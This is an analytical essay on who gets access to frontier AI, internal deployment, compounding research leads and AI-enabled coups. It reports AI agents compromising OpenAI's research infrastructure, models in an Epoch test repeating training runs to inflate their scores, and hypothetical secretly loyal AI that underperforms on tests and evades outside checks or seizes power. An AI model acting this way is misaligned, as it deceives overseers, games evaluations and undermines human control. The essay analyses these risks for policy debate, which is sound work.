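The first is security. Developers hold back models that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and intelligence agencies want to see new models early, partly because the models may find software flaws that the agencies secretly use. Developers also want to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Leicht cites reports that distillation helps companies such as China's DeepSeek stay only six to nine months behind. If a developer has six months to earn back its costs before a rival copies its model, it has a strong incentive to check its customers more carefully.

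The second is compute. Microsoft can sell one more copy of a program for almost nothing, but an AI developer needs chips to serve each new customer, so foreign and American customers compete for the same chips. This spring, Anthropic was so short of chips that it sought capacity from a rival, xAI. Large foreign markets therefore have less bargaining power than they had with ordinary software. Leicht also expects that American companies may get first claim on American AI, much as a recent US proposal, the GAIN Act, would have given them first refusal on American chips.

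The third is the US government. Leicht expects that once it has a formal role in approving access for security reasons, it will use that role for other purposes. The Trump administration already mixes issues this way, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock in trade talks.

Leicht argues that falling prices will not solve the problem, because by the time next year's cheap model matches this year's best, the richest users will have something better. A bank whose attackers have the newest model cannot defend itself well with last year's, however little it costs. The argument applies to contests, such as cyber defence or financial trading, where the outcome depends on having better AI than an opponent. It applies much less to a clinic that wants to translate letters to its patients, which only needs a model that translates well enough.

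The events since May support Leicht only in part. The government stepped in within weeks, as he had expected. But he also expected that the public would get full use of a new model only once its successor was on the way, and that the best models would keep getting more expensive. Instead, Anthropic has released a public version alongside each new restricted model since then: Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), and Fable 5.2 in November. The public versions are about as good as the restricted ones outside cybersecurity and biology, and the restricted model has become much cheaper. So far, security concerns have limited what people can do with the best models more than whether they can use them at all.

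### Four worlds for middle powers

How much other countries should fear a cut-off depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article, sort the possibilities by two variables. One is the speed of progress at the frontier. The other is the frontier premium, the advantage of the best models over open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Together these give four worlds, each of which would favour different countries:

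| World | Progress | Frontier premium | Likely winners | Likely losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | The leading country, and suppliers it cannot replace | Countries with nothing it needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The leading developers, and allies with good access | Countries in the lower tiers |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Countries that reorganise quickly | Countries whose companies and governments adapt slowly |
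| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Countries that put cheap AI to good use | Developers that hoped to charge far more for the best model |

Winter-Levy and colleagues describe a Chokepoint World in which huge amounts of compute bring large gains in ability, and developers learn to stop rivals from distilling their models. The United States would have the means and the motive to restrict access. Its security agencies would press for tighter limits as the models became better at hacking and warfare. Allied governments might still get access through lobbying, but the public would not get the most powerful systems.

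A large premium would still give the leader leverage if progress were slow, but other countries would have more time to negotiate or build their own systems. If the premium were small, a cut-off would do little harm. In Transform or Die, the danger for a country would instead be redesigning its industries more slowly than competitors using the same cheap AI.

Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the two variables are not independent. A fixed lag produces a larger gap when progress is fast, so fast progress can coexist with a small premium only if followers speed up along with the leader. Transform or Die, which combines the two, is therefore harder to reach than its equal share of the table suggests.

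Governments have to choose a strategy before they know which future they will face. Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend finding a chokepoint, a part of the AI supply chain that others cannot easily replace. A chokepoint would be useful in almost every future and most useful in the worst one. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a big bet that succeeded.

### Davidson's plan

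Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, starts from a more extreme forecast. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and thinks the United States could produce about 99% of the world's output. His plan is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It relies on the United States needing their help to stay ahead of China.

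In the first stage, middle powers would use this need to get AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. Davidson suggests several ways to do it:

- Host secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access.
- Use so much American AI that developers would lose a great deal by cutting them off.
- Buy large stakes in the developers once they sell shares to the public.
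- Support American foreign policy, while building a credible relationship with China as an alternative.
- Threaten, if necessary, to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States.

Access might be enough to keep these countries economically important. AI has to be combined with factories, skilled people and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If competition between developers keeps AI cheap, skilled workers and the owners of factories and brands could keep much of the profit.

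Leicht gives a more detailed version of the data-centre bargain. The host country would supply cheap energy under a contract that guarantees access to the best models. If the developer broke the contract, it would be left with an expensive building and no power. If the US government ordered a cut-off, it would anger American companies with money at stake. The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects such bargains in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), arguing that tying European industry to American developers would only deepen its dependence.

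Caffarra's objection is strongest against the idea of adopting as much AI as possible. Anthropic or OpenAI would lose more revenue if a large customer left, but that customer would also be harmed more by losing the model. And in June the government made the decision, and it may care less than a company does about lost sales. Data centres and chip equipment give better leverage because the host country can withhold them.

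Davidson does not recommend that middle powers build their own frontier models, because he thinks they would struggle to catch up. Leicht was also sceptical in May, but in the June interview he favoured a joint project by allied democracies, which would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford this, but they would risk spending the money without catching up, because the leading models would keep improving.

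The second stage of Davidson's plan is a fallback in case the first fails. Middle powers would demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but it could not use the AI to conquer them. In return, other countries would cooperate with the United States and leave its data centres alone.

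Davidson has serious doubts about this stage. A promise built into an AI means little if its owner can retrain it, replace it or switch it off. To make the promise binding, the United States would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which voters might well consider insane. To verify it, inspectors would need to check both how developers had trained the AI and whether people with other AIs could overpower it. The longer middle powers wait to make the demand, the less leverage they will have. Davidson therefore wants them to start with smaller requests, such as openness about how AI in the US government should behave, and military AI that obeys international law.

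Two parts of the first stage are dangerous too, because either could turn a dispute over access into a war. Davidson suggests that allies might eventually demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. He also wants middle powers to keep nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike, for bargaining power.

Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits to being biased, sees clear benefits in having several strong countries. If the American political system failed, the damage would not be global, and other democracies could press the United States to remain a democracy. But he also warns that more strong powers could make war more likely, and that they might race to build dangerous technology or hand control to AI that does not share human goals. It would be harder to stop everyone from making weapons that are easier to use than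 to defend against, such as engineered diseases. Even persuading middle powers to take superintelligence seriously could backfire if they then tried to speed up its arrival.

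## Unreleased models inside AI companies, and whether a lead grows

Foreign customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June could still use other good models, such as GPT-5.5. But people outside a company cannot use its unreleased models and may not even know they exist. The widest gap in access may therefore be between the staff of a few developers and everyone else, including the developers' own governments.

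Researchers call a developer's use of its own model "internal deployment." It matters more than most kinds of early access because the developer's staff use the model for AI research. If the model speeds up their work, they get the next model sooner, and that model may speed them up further. The developer could then turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one without any customer noticing.

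### What outsiders know

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, was an early attempt to describe internal deployment. It warned that a company could gain power undetected by keeping its strongest systems to itself, and acknowledged that outsiders knew very little about how companies were using their own models.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains how using a model internally differs from releasing it publicly. Staff may have a differently configured version of the model and more privileged access to it, and they use it for high-stakes work. Customers and journalists can find faults in a released model and press the company to fix them, but they can't scrutinize internal use this way. Most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a model. A regulator might not learn about a new ability until the developer has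 been using it for months.

The delay between internal use and release varies. Claude Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least a few weeks, and the public then waited another nine weeks for a model of its class, making a total of around three months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, shows that the company was running experiments on Astra-class models in July, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early October. The July experiments involved further training, so OpenAI's staff probably had the finished model for less time than those dates suggest.

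Some models may never be released. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. A developer that cannot make a model safe enough for customers might still use it for its own research, under security controls. The delay between internal use and public release would then be longest for the most dangerous models.

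Safety risks can also limit how much companies use their models internally. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system after discovering that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it moved work on Astra to more secure environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities, and the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved other work onto the chips, making up for about 85% of the decline, so the safety measures slowed work on Astra much more than they reduced total computing.

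### Bostrom's argument from lead time

Bostrom's case for a decisive strategic advantage compares a project's lead with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, he described the speed of a takeoff with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. At some point the AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do, and from then on each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Progress accelerates unless further improvements become harder at least as fast as the effort grows.

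Suppose one project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If a takeoff lasts two months, the leader finishes before the rival begins and is the only one with superintelligence for three months. If a takeoff lasts two years, the rival begins an eighth of the way through the leader's takeoff, and the two projects are close together for most of the period.

Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting days would probably leave one project in charge, while one lasting decades would probably leave several. A takeoff of months or years could have either result. Many researchers now expect this middle case, in which the size of the starting lead may matter less than whether the lead grows. The leader would also need time to turn better AI into weapons, money or political control, perhaps by seizing a government.

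### A simple model of a growing lead

The following model is only an illustration. It measures a lead in months of ordinary progress, meaning the progress a developer makes in a month without any special help from AI. The follower advances at a speed of 1 and the leader at a speed of s. If the leader starts L months ahead, then after T months:

lead = L + (s − 1) × T

If the leader starts 3 months ahead and moves twice as fast as the follower, it makes 24 months of progress in a year while the follower makes 12, so its lead grows to 15 months.

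A compounding lead grows faster than this because the leader's speed, s, increases as the models improve. If s is 2 for the first six months and 4 for the next six, the lead after a year is 27 months.

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. In reality it can copy published methods, hire the leader's staff and study its products. Suppose that each month, the follower gains an extra k months of progress for every month it is behind. The follower speeds up as it falls further back, until it moves as fast as the leader and the lead stops changing:

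settled lead = (s − 1) ÷ k

If s is 2 and k is 0.25, the lead settles at 4 months. At that distance, the follower gains one extra month of progress every month, which doubles its speed. It would reach the leader's current position in two calendar months. Copying also shrinks large leads. With the same numbers, a 15-month lead would fall to about four and a half months within a year.

The table shows how much the result depends on the two numbers. The lead is 3 months at the start in every case.

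| Leader's speed (s) | Lead after a year with no copying | Settled lead if k = 0.1 | Settled lead if k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 7.8 months | 4 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 39 months | 30 months | 12 months |

People who expect a runaway lead think that s will keep rising and that k is small, or that the leader can make k small through secrecy. Their opponents expect a modest s and a large k.

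People can easily overestimate s by comparing the leader's speed with its own past speed instead of its rival's. If AI doubles the speed of both companies, s is still 1 and the lead does not grow.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

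METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had raised Anthropic's speed to around 1.7 times the old rate.

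A jump in progress could have other explanations. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals or had a one-off increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

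The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than other companies do.

How fast Anthropic's lead grows depends as much on the whole field's speedup (1.4) as on Anthropic's own (1.9). If both figures are right, and Anthropic and the field moved at the same speed before, Anthropic is now about 1.4 times as fast as the field (1.9 divided by 1.4). Its lead would then grow by about four months a year, assuming nobody copies anything. Using METR's headline figure as s would give twelve months. The true number could be somewhat higher than four, because the field's speedup includes the effect of Anthropic's own models.

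### What Anthropic kept private

METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was among the outsiders with the best access, but it could not see everything that Anthropic's staff could. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models.

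The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up the company's research. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called it plausible that the true number was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators.

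The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the review, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

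METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's evidence in May. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

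Outsiders therefore get some warning that a company is accelerating, but the warning comes late and they cannot check it. A government that relied on Anthropic's public statement in August would have thought the company was further from its threshold than Anthropic believed.

### Can AI do the research itself?

A twofold speed-up is large, but a lead would run away only if s kept rising. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar estimate for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

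Both extrapolate from about a year of data at one company. Test scores on well-specified tasks also leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing which idea is worth a month of work. METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

In its September figures, OpenAI reported that AI agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As recently as May, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. But the agents did very little high-level planning, and when they succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half the time they had needed at least one human intervention.

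In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents working alone had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

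Such figures are hard to turn into a value for s. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output (Kwa 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful because people write more code of little value when writing it takes almost no effort.

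Even if each researcher gets twice as much done, the company may not progress twice as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, and the researchers spend five of them waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. An AI that did all the other work instantly would only double the project's speed. To go faster, the company would need more chips or a way to learn more from each experiment. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks.

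The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a project by itself, from first idea to final result (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Epoch gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

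Both models did badly. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to reach 35% of the human method's gain, but its approach made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for this. The approach also seemed to borrow from older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well by chance. Their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would need to check such work carefully, which would offset some of the time AI saves.

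The human paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still could not fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method from memory. Fable 5.1 stopped trying to rebuild it after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that AI struggles both to come up with research ideas and to carry them out.

Epoch tested only one problem, and its result may not hold for long because models are improving quickly. The result is compatible with METR's because Anthropic's researchers can work much faster with AI help even if the AI would fail alone. Together, the studies suggest that AI has raised s but has not yet made it grow by itself.

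### How rivals catch up

The best evidence against a runaway lead is how close the top companies still are. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic led by roughly four months. Eight days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, confirms that these two models top the index, although neither met the standard Epoch sets for its own employees when Epoch tried them on real tasks.

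OpenAI had been developing its model at the same time, not copying four months of progress in eight days, so the tie is mainly evidence that the two companies are moving at similar speeds and that s is close to 1 between them. But the tie is only between released models. Each company may have something better in-house, and nobody outside can tell whether those models are also tied.

Researchers who change jobs bring their new employer knowledge of what worked and, just as usefully, what failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Published research spreads even more easily. GPT-6 Astra could partly rebuild the method in Epoch's test because its training data had probably included the paper.

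Anthropic's redactions are indirect evidence that copying works, because the company thought that a few measurements and descriptions of its progress could help its rivals. A leader can therefore reduce k by publishing less and guarding its results more closely.

Keeping a model in-house also protects it from distillation, since a rival cannot train on the outputs of a model it cannot use. The rival would have to steal the model or reach the same ability independently. If AI agents eventually do most of the research, fewer people will know how the best models work, so hiring them away will help rivals less. Today's fast copying is therefore only moderate evidence that copying will stay fast if companies automate their research and release less of what they build.

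Compute can slow the growth of a lead or speed it up. A leader that has to wait for experiments to run cannot accelerate without limit, and a rival with as many chips can run just as many experiments. But a better model brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, a cycle Todd describes as a flywheel. A follower that knows exactly how the leader built its model could still fall behind if it could not afford to train one like it.

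A lead seems unlikely to keep growing for years while several companies have similar models and amounts of compute, but a shorter burst is more plausible. If one company secretly automated its research six months before the others, its speed, s, could rise sharply before rivals had anything to copy. At a speed of 4 for six months, with no copying, a 3-month lead would grow to 21 months. Whether that would let the leader dominate anyone depends on what it could do with the lead in the time available.

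### Rules for using a model to build the next one

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four of these cycles a year, however quickly its AI worked.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a developer should also have to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Amodei's version would slow everyone down without giving outsiders the model. With Patel's condition, rivals could use the leader's best model in their own research before the leader did, so the leader would gain little speed relative to them. Outsiders would also have three months to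 find faults in the model.

Patel's condition would work poorly for a model that is too dangerous to release. The developer would have to either keep the model out of its own research or release it with safeguards that might fail. A developer could also release a heavily restricted version and use the full one itself, much as Anthropic now sells Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users. To prevent that, the law would have to specify how similar the two versions must be, and inspectors would need enough access to compare them. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that such access is possible, but Anthropic invited METR and decided what it could publish.

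## The coup scenario: a small group with exclusive access

The leaders of an AI company with a large secret lead might use it to seek political power rather than just money. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. The report argues that heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try.

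The argument is about AI much more capable than today's. It would have to surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and be able to control robots that do a soldier's job. In April 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly reach this level within five or ten years.

### Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented story. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

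Reeves then begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. He has an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation of AI builds this loyalty into the next. Outside testers find nothing, because nobody else has AI good enough to detect it. Soon the US military is using drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

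Reeves tampers with the AI because he distrusts the people who are about to get it, not because he set out to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible scenarios begin this way, with someone who at first wants only a moderate amount of power.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. In 1973, President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and its two most senior officials left rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but by then it was a public scandal.

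People who plan a coup need cooperation too. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most wait to see who is winning and then join that side. A small part of an army can therefore succeed if it persuades the rest that it has already won. The plotters must then govern, and Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with it.

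AI could remove the constraints that soldiers, officials and workers place on a small group trying to seize power. A robot would not refuse to fire on a crowd unless someone had trained it to, and an AI official would not resign in protest or talk to a newspaper. If AI could also do most of the work in the economy, strikes would lose their force.

Davidson suggests that a plotter would need to control only 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers might think it safest for military AI to stand aside whenever the law is unclear, but this would help a plotter in the same way that soldiers do when they wait to see who wins.

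### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader, meaning that it reliably does what that person wants. In one of their examples, a country rushes to deploy robot soldiers during a crisis. Its engineers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The leader can do all this in public. Davidson thinks it might be legal in the United States for military robots simply to obey the president as commander-in-chief, though contrary to the intent of the Constitution.

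AI could also have hidden loyalties, like the systems in Prometheus. Researchers have already trained models to conceal a goal until they can act on it, but Davidson and colleagues call the deception achieved so far basic and easy to discover. A company boss who tried this would also risk being exposed years later, since a better test in five years could reveal the plot if anyone had kept a copy of the model. Armed forces will probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems, so the boss would need the hidden loyalty to spread from a general model into all the equipment it helped design.

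The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is good at the tasks a coup requires. Such access could make a coup more likely even if no army or ministry had adopted AI.

Each factor makes the others more dangerous. Reeves has replaced his staff with openly loyal AI, so no human researcher is left to notice when he adds a hidden loyalty. His exclusive access to the best AI leaves outside testers without the tools to find it, and gives him better advice than anyone who might oppose him. Hidden loyalty can also create exclusive access, because a secretly loyal model could give its master full help and everyone else worse work and misleading advice. Two people using what looks like the same model could then have very unequal access.

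### Fewer projects at the frontier

Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow in two ways, starting with the number of companies or governments that can build frontier AI.

High costs could limit frontier AI to a few developers. One estimate puts the cost of the largest training run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Frontier AI also resembles a natural monopoly, since a developer pays an enormous amount to build a model and relatively little to serve each extra customer. The first developer to automate its research might pull further ahead, and could then use its lead to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage them. Finally, a government might merge all the projects into one for security reasons, as happens in Prometheus. An advisory commission of the US Congress has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

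They also give evidence against their own forecast. The data on the models that cost the most to train include only four groups for 2000 to 2020, but more than twenty after that. The cost of developing a frontier model was rising 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach any given level of performance was falling threefold a year. If cost is proportional to compute, a follower could match the leader's year-old models for about 13% of what the leader was now spending (1 ÷ (2.5 × 3)).

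More than one project is still at the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November 2026. Of the events that could leave only one, a government merger is the hardest to forecast, because it depends on a political decision and could happen quickly.

### Fewer people inside each project

Access can also narrow within a company. Many of a developer's employees can use its newest model today, but Davidson and colleagues expect this to change as models become more dangerous. The company might bar most staff from using a model that can design weapons. But its chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, perhaps to save time or reduce legal liability. A president could make the same demand in the name of national security.

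Automation would narrow access further. Researchers can use the best models today because they need them for their work. If AI took over that work, a company could send the researchers home and leave a few executives in charge of an enormous AI workforce.

Executives also decide who gets computing power. OpenAI's o1 model scored around 20% on a mathematics competition when it used little computing power per answer, and around 80% when it used much more. A leader with more computing power could therefore have much more capable AI than the staff has, even if everyone used the same model.

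Such a group might be able to hide how capable its AI was. A model secretly loyal to the group, for example, could do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI still know enough about unreleased models to worry about them, so this knowledge is not yet limited to a handful of executives. This is a useful protection because employees can only raise the alarm about a model if they know it exists. It could disappear if companies automate most of their research.

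### How many AI workers could a company run?

The report estimates how large an AI workforce one company could have in 2030. It divides the company's computing power by the amount that a human brain uses:

number of copies = company's computing power ÷ computing power of one brain

Forecasts by Epoch AI suggest that the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the report assumes the company gets 40% of that in practice. The total is 8 × 10²² operations a second, which the report rounds up to 10²³. Estimates of the human brain's computing speed range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

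An AI can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times as many as the average American worker.

| | If a brain uses 10¹⁷ | If a brain uses 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Equivalent human workers | 5 million | 50 billion |
| Compared with the world's 20 million researchers | A quarter as many | 2,500 times as many |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. Davidson and colleagues think the higher figure is more plausible, or even too low, partly because an AI can learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

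The calculation's most questionable assumption is that AI will do as much with each operation as a brain does. It also assumes that the company runs copies on all its chips, leaving none for customers or for training new models. A plotter who secretly diverted 1% of the chips would have the equivalent of 50,000 to 500 million workers. Even 50,000 tireless experts would greatly strengthen a conspiracy, although they would still have to wait for experiments and factories.

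### Davidson's 10% estimate

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, and called the number "very made up". He gives about the same probability to a takeover by AI systems acting for themselves.

He thinks several of the conditions are fairly likely: very few companies will have superintelligent AI, there will be few effective checks on their leaders, and those leaders will use the AI to gain at least a little more influence. As an early example, he says Elon Musk has altered the instructions of the chatbot Grok so that it promotes political views Musk likes.

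Davidson was less sure that anyone would take an egregious step, such as adding a hidden loyalty, or that the plot would then succeed. He suggested a 40% chance for each, or 16% combined, which he considered roughly in the range of 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a head of state could each attempt a coup.

He gave no time frame for the estimate in that interview. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces another interview with him, gives it as 10% over the next 30 years.

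The result depends heavily on the guesses. If each uncertain step had a 20% chance, the overall probability would be 4%. Coups in rich democracies are too rare to provide a useful base rate, so the estimate is best read as one well-informed researcher's view that the danger is serious.

### Is better planning enough without force?

Exclusive access gives a plotter better advice, but someone or something still has to carry out the plan. Davidson said it was "a lot less clear" that a head of state could stage a coup with exclusive access alone. Most obviously, the plotter would use that access to get loyal AI into the army and government, by finding the best political strategy or the best way to hide the AI's loyalty. Otherwise, the plotter would need AI that could quickly design and build powerful new weapons outside the official armed forces. Davidson admits that this relies on the more "sci-fi-esque"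 claims about superintelligence.

AI may become persuasive before it becomes a great strategist. Davidson recalls an experiment on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The AI's comments ranked near the top for persuasiveness. He expects strategic planning to come later than coding and mathematics, because a developer can check a proof automatically but can't easily check a political plan.

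AI that could only help with planning would probably be more useful to a president than to a company's chief executive. A president already commands the police, appoints officials and can propose laws. Davidson's main example is the executive coup in Venezuela, where the head of state overcame the courts and other opponents in a long struggle. Better advice at each stage could help a president win such a struggle. A chief executive has no comparable authority and would need to acquire force.

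### Would rival developers stop it?

If two companies have similar models, neither has exclusive access. Each could inspect the other's AI for hidden loyalties, and an army could use both. For example, Davidson suggests that an OpenAI system might control a robot while an Anthropic system could shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems. He thinks two separate developers would provide much of the protection against a coup, as long as they train their systems independently.

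This is a good answer to the Prometheus scenario, in which Reeves succeeds largely because nobody can check his work. But competition doesn't make anyone install a second system. A government would have to require it before the robots went into service, and the second developer would need to be close enough in ability to find what the first had hidden. If AI research had sped up dramatically, a developer only a few months behind might be unable to find it.

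Rivals are a weaker check on a head of state. A president who wants openly loyal AI can ask every company for it and buy from whichever agrees. Other people could learn of the danger from their own AI, but they could not install that AI on robots the government controls.

### Would a plotter trust the AI?

Someone who uses AI to seize power must rely on it when few people could intervene. If the AI only appears to share the plotter's goals, it might take power for itself. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, hoped this risk would deter company leaders. A model that can hide its loyalty to its maker from everyone else might also be hiding another goal from its maker. Even a 5% chance of that is a large risk for someone who already has a comfortable life.

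Davidson was not convinced that outsiders' tests would reveal hidden loyalties, because a company could train a model to pass them while keeping better tests of its own that the model had never seen. He also expects hidden loyalties to become possible before AI can deceive its own developers. A plotter could have a million AI researchers work out how to get a model through the tests, whereas a model with its own secret goal would have to work that out alone.

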